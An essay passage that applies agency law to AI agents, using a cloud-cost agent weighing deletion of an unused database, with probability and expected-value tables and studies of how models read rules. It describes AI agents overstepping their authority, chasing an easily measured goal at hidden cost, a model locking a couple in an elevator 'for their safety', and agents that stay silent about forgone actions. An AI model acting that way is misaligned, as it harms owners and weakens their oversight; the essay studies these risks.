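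Past dealings can also widen an agent's authority, even if the principal says nothing. Suppose the babysitter takes the children away overnight, and the parent sees the hotel on her card statement and pays the bill without complaint. A month later, the parent leaves the card again with the same instruction. The babysitter can now reasonably believe that an overnight trip is acceptable, even if she had no authority for the first one. This applies only if the parent knew about the trip and could have objected. It also covers only similar trips, so a night at a nearby hotel would not justify a week abroad.

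An agent's past restraint is usually much weaker evidence of a limit. Authority comes from what the principal communicates, and the agent's decision not to do something may be no evidence of what the principal wants. The babysitter may have stayed home for three years because she dislikes driving or because the children were too young for rollercoasters. Frankfurter's inference about the Federal Trade Commission assumed that officials were alert to use any power they had, but few babysitters are that eager to take children to hotels.

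Some invented figures illustrate the difference. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the parent's instruction covers overnight trips. If she learned of a trip, she would object 90 percent of the time if she had not wanted to allow it and 5 percent of the time if she had. Her silence after learning of the first trip then raises the 30 percent to about 80 percent. Suppose instead that the babysitter has never taken such a trip. The chance of that might be 90 percent if the instruction covers trips and 99 percent if it does not, since most babysitters would stay home either way. The 30 percent then falls only to about 28 percent.

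Restraint is better evidence when the principal knows about it and keeps repeating the instruction. If the grocer asks for apples every Monday and the clerk always brings back about 200, both will come to understand "buy apples" as an order for about that many, because the grocer renews the instruction each week knowing what the clerk bought before. The clerk's restraint is much weaker evidence if she gave a single standing instruction ten years ago and never mentioned it again, because she may not know how the clerk has been interpreting it.

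An agent can also disclaim a power. Suppose the property manager tells the owner that she does not think she may sign leases longer than a year, and the owner then goes abroad for six months without setting any limit on leases. If the manager later rereads her instructions and signs a five-year lease, she will find it hard to show that she reasonably believed the owner wanted it, because she knew the owner had heard her narrower interpretation and might be relying on it. The owner's position is similar to that of Congress after the FDA's tobacco disclaimers, except that the manager could have told the owner she had changed her mind and waited for an answer.

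### A principal who can answer

A private principal is usually one living person, so the agent can ask her what she meant. The parent can settle the amusement park question in a short phone call. Congress is a large body whose members may have voted for the same words for different reasons, and most of those who passed an old statute have left office. If the parent dislikes an overnight trip, she only has to say so, which makes her silence more informative than Congress's.

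Guessing is also harder to excuse when an agent can easily ask. An agent who chooses not to ask because she expects the answer to be no does not reasonably believe that the principal wants her to go ahead. An agency usually has to act on its own interpretation of an old statute and then defend it in court, so acting without first getting an answer from Congress is much weaker evidence of bad faith.

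A parent can also correct a babysitter more quickly than Congress can correct an agency. If she disliked the trip, she can hire someone else next weekend or add a sentence to her instructions. Gorsuch pointed out in the Supreme Court that a private principal can withdraw an agent's authority for the future, while Congress may find it almost impossible to recover a power once a court has upheld it. This is a good reason to be stricter with agencies than with babysitters.

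But withdrawing authority for the future does not undo what the agent has already done. The parent still has to pay the hotel, and an owner may be bound for five years by a lease she never wanted. Whether the agent should ask first therefore depends more on how much harm a mistake could do, and whether the principal could reverse it, than on whether the act is new. A babysitter who has never taken the children to a museum can reasonably do so without asking, because parents give general instructions partly to avoid a phone call about every new outing.

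## Whether an AI agent should distrust a first-time reading

An AI agent can be in much the same position as the babysitter. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2025) distinguishes language models, which produce content on request, from AI agents, which plan and carry out whole tasks with little human supervision. Such an agent often works under a standing instruction, and it may at some point arrive at a first-time reading, an interpretation in which the words seem to permit a kind of action it has never taken.

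Suppose the owner of a small online shop rents computers and storage from a cloud provider and has told an AI agent to "keep cloud costs under control". For a year the agent has looked for computers that sit idle most of the day and replaced them with smaller, cheaper ones. If one of these changes slows the shop's website, the agent can reverse it in minutes. This month it finds a database that no program has read or changed for ninety days. Deleting it would save $40 over the next year, but the agent has never deleted anything.

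The instruction arguably covers the deletion, because unused storage is an avoidable cost. But the database might hold the only copy of old orders that the owner's accountant needs every spring. The sum is small, so nobody could object that the agent is claiming an enormous power. The deletion is doubtful for two separate reasons, which are that it is new and that the agent may be unable to undo it.

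### What a year without deletions shows

The agent's restraint, like an agency's silence, is informative only if the agent had chances to delete something and passed them up. Every database may have been in daily use until the summer, or the agent's login may have let it resize machines but not delete data until the owner widened its permissions last week. In either case, the year without deletions is no evidence of what she wanted.

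It may also be unclear which system held back. The developer may have replaced the model behind the agent several times during the year, and each version may have had different tools. An agent may also start each run with no memory of the last one, except for saved notes or logs. If the log lists only completed actions, the agent cannot tell whether it decided against deleting the database in an earlier run or never noticed the database.

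Even a recorded decision to leave the database alone would prove little about the owner's wishes. Frankfurter trusted the FTC's officials partly because they knew their statute well, but an earlier run of the agent had the same five-word instruction as the present one. Its reading deserves extra weight only if it had information that has since disappeared, such as a conversation in which the owner explained what she meant. Repeated restraint doesn't add much evidence either, because if the same model reads the same words every night, 365 nights of restraint amount to little more than one judgment.

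A refusal by the owner is much better evidence, because the answer depends on her wishes. The figures below are invented. They come from applying Bayes' rule to four things the agent might know, starting from an 80 percent chance that she has authorized the deletion.

| What the agent knows | Chance of this if she has authorized the deletion | Chance of this if she has not | Probability of authority afterwards |
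|---|---|---|---|
| It gained the ability to delete data this morning | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Earlier models ran all year, and their logs show no deletions | 90% | 100% | 78% |
| The same model, with a full memory, looked at dormant databases every month and left them | 50% | 95% | 68% |
| The owner refused a similar deletion when the agent asked in March | 5% | 60% | 25% |

A refusal can also mislead an agent that records it without the reason. The owner may have refused in March because her accountant was using the old orders that week, and that reason would not apply in October.

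Suppose the agent's March report told the owner that it never deletes data. A language model can write such a sentence without carefully analyzing its authority, so the statement is weak evidence of what her instruction means. But if she read it and cancelled her separate backups, the statement matters mainly because it made a mistaken deletion more harmful, and much less as evidence against the agent's authority.

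### When to ask

Doubt about permission does not by itself tell the agent what to do. Let p be the probability that the owner has authorized the deletion, B the benefit if she has, H the harm if she has not, and c the cost of asking her, including her time and any delay. The agent's three options then have these average values:

- Deleting without asking is worth pB − (1 − p)H.
- Asking, and deleting only if she agrees, is worth pB − c.
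- Leaving the database alone is worth 0.

Asking is therefore better than deleting when c < (1 − p)H, that is, when the burden of asking is smaller than the harm the agent should expect from guessing. Asking is better than doing nothing when c < pB, so a tiny saving may not justify a question.

In the example, p is 0.8, B is $40 and c is $5. The best choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

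| Harm if she has not authorized it | Delete now | Ask first | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | −$68 | $27 | $0 |
| $10 | $30 | $27 | $0 |

If losing the database would cost $500, the agent should ask before deleting it. If the loss would cost only $10, perhaps because a tested backup would restore everything quickly, the agent does slightly better to delete the database and report what it did, even though it is just as unsure of its authority.

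The agent's record of non-use makes little difference to these choices. When a mistake would cost $500, the agent would have to be more than 99 percent sure of its authority before deleting without asking, so it should ask in all four situations in the earlier table. When a mistake would cost $10, it needs to be only more than 50 percent sure. Its confidence stays above that level after any of the three kinds of non-use and falls below it only after the owner's refusal. With other figures, a year of non-use could change the decision, but only if the choice was already close.

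An agent that is certain of its reading sets p to 1 and has no reason to ask, however large H is. Kolt mentions a proposal to prevent this by training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, so that they are more likely to seek clarification. The agent's estimate of p also needs to be roughly right, because an agent that overestimates its authority will ask too rarely even if its arithmetic is correct.

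The calculation assumes that a correct answer comes in time. Waiting a month for the owner to return from holiday would cost less than $4 in database charges. If a faulty program were running up $1,000 an hour in charges, the agent might have to pause it before anyone answered.

The owner may also approve a request without reading it properly. If she mistakenly approved 10 percent of the deletions she does not want, asking would still be worth $17 on average with $500 at stake. Above 27 percent, the agent would do better to leave the database alone than to ask. Careless approval probably becomes more common as questions multiply, so an agent that asks about everything may make its questions less useful. Kolt adds that clarification can burden the principal and make delegation less valuable.

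A more serious objection is that the formula can lead the agent to act without permission. If p were only 0.25 and the harm only $1, an agent following the formula would delete the database, although the owner probably has not authorized it. That result conflicts with the rule of actual authority. The agent should therefore act only if it reasonably believes the owner wants the deletion, and even then it should use the formula to decide whether to ask first.

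Reporting matters because an agent that mistakes its authority once tends to repeat the mistake. If the instruction does not cover one dormant database, it probably does not cover the other nineteen that the agent may find this year. If the agent reports the first deletion promptly, the owner can stop the rest, and a wrong guess costs her $10 instead of $200.

The agent can often reduce the harm without settling what the instruction means. It could copy the database to cheap storage, check that the copy works, and block access to the original for a month to see whether anything fails. These steps are also new, but the agent can reverse them, which is the most important way they resemble resizing a machine.

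### What developers tell their models

The published guidance for two leading families of models relies on similar considerations. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models to interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want major changes to its content.

In one of Anthropic's programming examples, if Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one it was asked to fix, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. By the same reasoning, the cloud agent could mention the dormant database in its next report and leave the decision to the owner.

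Anthropic wants Claude to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous, but not to ask unnecessary questions during simple tasks. It also does not want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request. Deleting the only copy of the old orders could be such an action, but deleting a database with a tested backup probably would not be.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it expects agents with incomplete instructions to fill in details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Both companies are concerned with uncertainty about what the user wants (1 − p in the formula) and the damage a mistake could do (H).

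Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate a situation. It makes an exception where errors are so serious that predictability becomes critical. An owner might reasonably treat deletion as such a case and tell the agent never to delete stored data without asking, even if the agent occasionally asks unnecessarily.

Anthropic's guidance also suggests treating old permissions and old refusals differently. Under it, Claude should be more cautious about instructions that unlock unusual behavior than about instructions to be more conservative, and should treat commands found in documents as information rather than orders it must obey. A note in the cloud agent's log that the owner allows deletions therefore needs more checking than a note that she forbids them. A false prohibition would leave the shop paying for some unused storage, but a false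 permission could lead the agent to destroy the shop's records.

These documents are evidence of what the companies want, not of how their models behave. Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

### Why a convenient reading deserves suspicion

An agent that wants to extend its own power has a reason to read its instructions broadly, though Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that current AI agents pursue self-interest. An agent with no interests of its own can also arrive at a convenient reading. Kolt warns that capable agents are likely to achieve easily measured goals at the expense of others. If the owner judges the cloud agent by the monthly bill, a deletion improves the result immediately, but the loss of old orders doesn't appear in the bill.

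The timing makes this worse, because after a year the agent has already resized most of the idle machines and can cut costs much further only by doing something new. If it then considers many readings of the instruction and chooses the one that saves the most, it will tend to choose one that goes too far. This is a strong reason to distrust a first-time reading, but it depends on how the agent found the reading. A newly installed agent that searched in the same way would deserve the same distrust.

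Agency law addresses the human version of the problem through the duty of loyalty. Kolt explains that an agent may not exploit gaps in the principal's instructions to benefit itself or a third party without the principal's consent. A cloud provider's own agent might deserve suspicion for the opposite reason, because the provider earns more if the shop keeps paying for storage it does not use.

There is also some experimental evidence that language models tend to read rules broadly. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into rules for a chatbot's replies. One rule was to minimize assumptions about the user that the conversation did not support. Five openly available models then judged whether replies drawn from a test set of 5,000 real chatbot conversations complied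 with the rules.

To find each model's usual approach, the researchers compared its unguided judgments with those it gave when told to read a rule narrowly or broadly. They used only conversations in which the two readings gave opposite results. On average, all five models sided more often with the broad reading, although most favored the narrow one on a few rules.

The models also disagreed with one another. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. This rose to more than 85 percent for two vague rules, one of which required replies to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit. An agent may therefore read an instruction in a new way because the developer has replaced its model, even though neither the instruction nor the owner's needs have changed. The owner has no reason to expect the new reading unless somebody tells her about the replacement.

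The finding about broad readings is harder to apply to the cloud agent. Most of these rules impose duties or prohibitions, and a broad reading of a prohibition makes a model more restrained, but a broad reading of "keep cloud costs under control" gives the agent more freedom. A model could favor broad readings that restrain it without favoring those that give it more freedom.

He and his colleagues give one example in which a duty to protect people led a model toward drastic action. They told GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, that it operated an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to let humans come to harm. They said the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus and a couple wanted to go to the lobby. The model locked the couple in the elevator for their safety and released them only after the researchers said that some time had passed. This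 conversation about an imaginary elevator illustrates the danger but doesn't show how often it occurs.

### Clearer instructions and what the experiments leave out

He and colleagues then tested two ways to make interpretations more consistent. They measured disagreement by entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of readers who reach judgment y, such as "complies" or "does not comply". The score is 0 when all readers agree. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when readers split evenly between two answers, and about 0.41 when one of twelve readers disagrees with the rest.

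In the first method, the researchers told the models how to interpret a rule, using twelve strategies adapted from legal interpretation. They tried it on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement among the models. For each rule, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models got no strategy. But the benefit varied, and for some rules only a few strategies helped.

The second method was to rewrite the rules. One model judged compliance using all twelve strategies, to simulate twelve readers, and another proposed clearer wording. Average disagreement on the five rules tested was between 0.27 and 0.41 before the rewriting and below 0.10 afterward. For example, disagreement fell from 0.413 to 0.033 when a rule that replies must "minimize overall threats to humanity" was changed to say that they must "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity".

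More consistent wording is not always more faithful. One revision replaced a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture with a ban on promoting or condoning it. Most of the seven people who reviewed the changes saw no substantial shift in meaning, but a reply that says nothing against torture could satisfy the new rule but break the old one. He et al. accept that their method does not guarantee agreement with the rule author's intent.

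The shop owner knows what she wants, so she can avoid this problem by writing, "Resize or stop idle machines to save money, but ask me before deleting stored data." She probably won't think of every such limit in advance, so the agent could also test its interpretation on several models and ask her when they disagree. Agreement among the models would be less reassuring, because they may share the same bias.

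None of these experiments directly tests a first-time reading. The models judged chat replies against rules and had no standing instruction, record of earlier actions, or power to do damage. The results cannot show whether a year of restraint changes, or should change, how a model interprets its authority. A direct test could give many copies of an agent the same cloud instruction and dormant database, and vary only the log. Some copies would see no history, others a year of resizing, and others a refusal by the owner. Researchers could compare how often each group deleted the database, asked first, or left it alone.

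### How suspicion can freeze old habits

An agent that distrusts every new reading may keep doing what was useful last year after the owner's needs have changed. Suppose the shop gives up its wholesale business in July, leaving ten databases unused, and storage now makes up half of the cloud bill. An agent that kept to its established practice of only resizing machines would fail to keep costs under control.

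The owner may have worded the instruction broadly for this reason. Kolt cites the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who adds that a principal may expect the agent to know more than the principal does when it is time to act. Anthropic similarly argues that an unhelpful response from its own models is never automatically safe.

Past practice is an especially poor limit on an agent's powers when the agent has improved. Last year's model may have been unable to check which programs used a database or whether a backup worked. If the present model can do both, its predecessor's caution was sensible but no longer fits. A strict rule against new uses would also encourage developers to have their agents try every arguable power early, much as the courts' approach may encourage agencies to do.

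These objections are strong against an agent that silently does nothing, but much weaker against one that asks. If the cloud agent tells the owner about the ten databases, she can change the practice with a one-line reply. The greater danger is that she never learns what the agent decided not to do. A monthly report that lists only completed actions would hide these decisions, so the agent should also report any large savings it did not pursue because it doubted its authority.

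### Permissions, reasons and records

Kolt, a legal scholar, uses an example much more open-ended than the cloud instruction. A user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The user does not say which platform to use, what transactions are acceptable or how to attract customers. Kolt expects that AI agents, much like human agents, will need to combine reasonable inference with requests for clarification, because simple rules such as avoiding illegal conduct leave too much undecided.

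Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, prefer to treat agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. They emphasize application programming interfaces, through which one program sends requests to another. The shop's cloud provider could reject any deletion request from the agent's login, however the agent interpreted the owner's instruction. This is more reliable than hoping for a cautious interpretation but less flexible, because the agent could not delete a database that the owner plainly wanted gone until someone changed the agent's permissions.

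A technical permission does not prove authority, either. The owner may have given the agent a login with full access because that was quicker than choosing individual permissions. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who observed that people entrusted with power may be authorized to use it for fewer purposes than they are able to. The cloud agent should treat its ability to delete the database as weak evidence that the owner wants it deleted. A permission that she added last week specifically for deleting old data would be much stronger evidence.

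Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, applies administrative law more directly. He discusses AI systems that help govern other AI systems, for example by proposing the level of risk at which a company must run a full safety evaluation. He suggests, by analogy with the major questions doctrine, that humans might need to design the most important safeguards themselves, or closely supervise any AI system that designs them.

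His argument depends on how important the decision is, not on how long an AI system has gone without making it. By that reasoning, the cloud agent would not need explicit permission to delete a $40 database merely because it had never deleted one. It might need permission to move the entire shop to another cloud provider, even if an earlier agent had done so.

Caputo also recommends that AI systems give reasons for their decisions, as agencies must, and notes that agencies have to give their true reasons, not justifications they invent later. Before deleting the database, the cloud agent could write down why it thinks the instruction covers it. Desai and Riedl likewise want agents to explain their actions in advance, so that users can prevent mistakes as well as correct them. An explanation is useful only if it is accurate, but Kolt considers it scientifically unresolved whether AI agents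 accurately communicate what they "know". The owner can at least check factual claims, such as that no program has used the database for ninety days.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, suggest that methods of legal interpretation could guide AI systems in new situations. They discuss rules for reading texts, appeals to general principles, and collections of past decisions that a system could consult as a court consults precedent. They warn that AI systems cannot yet make the complex moral judgments that good reasoning from precedent requires.

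A record of past decisions would be more useful to the cloud agent than a record of past inaction. The most useful entries would be the owner's answers and her reasons for them. If she says the agent may delete a database after six months without use, as long as it keeps a backup for a year, the agent can apply that answer to the next unused database without asking again.
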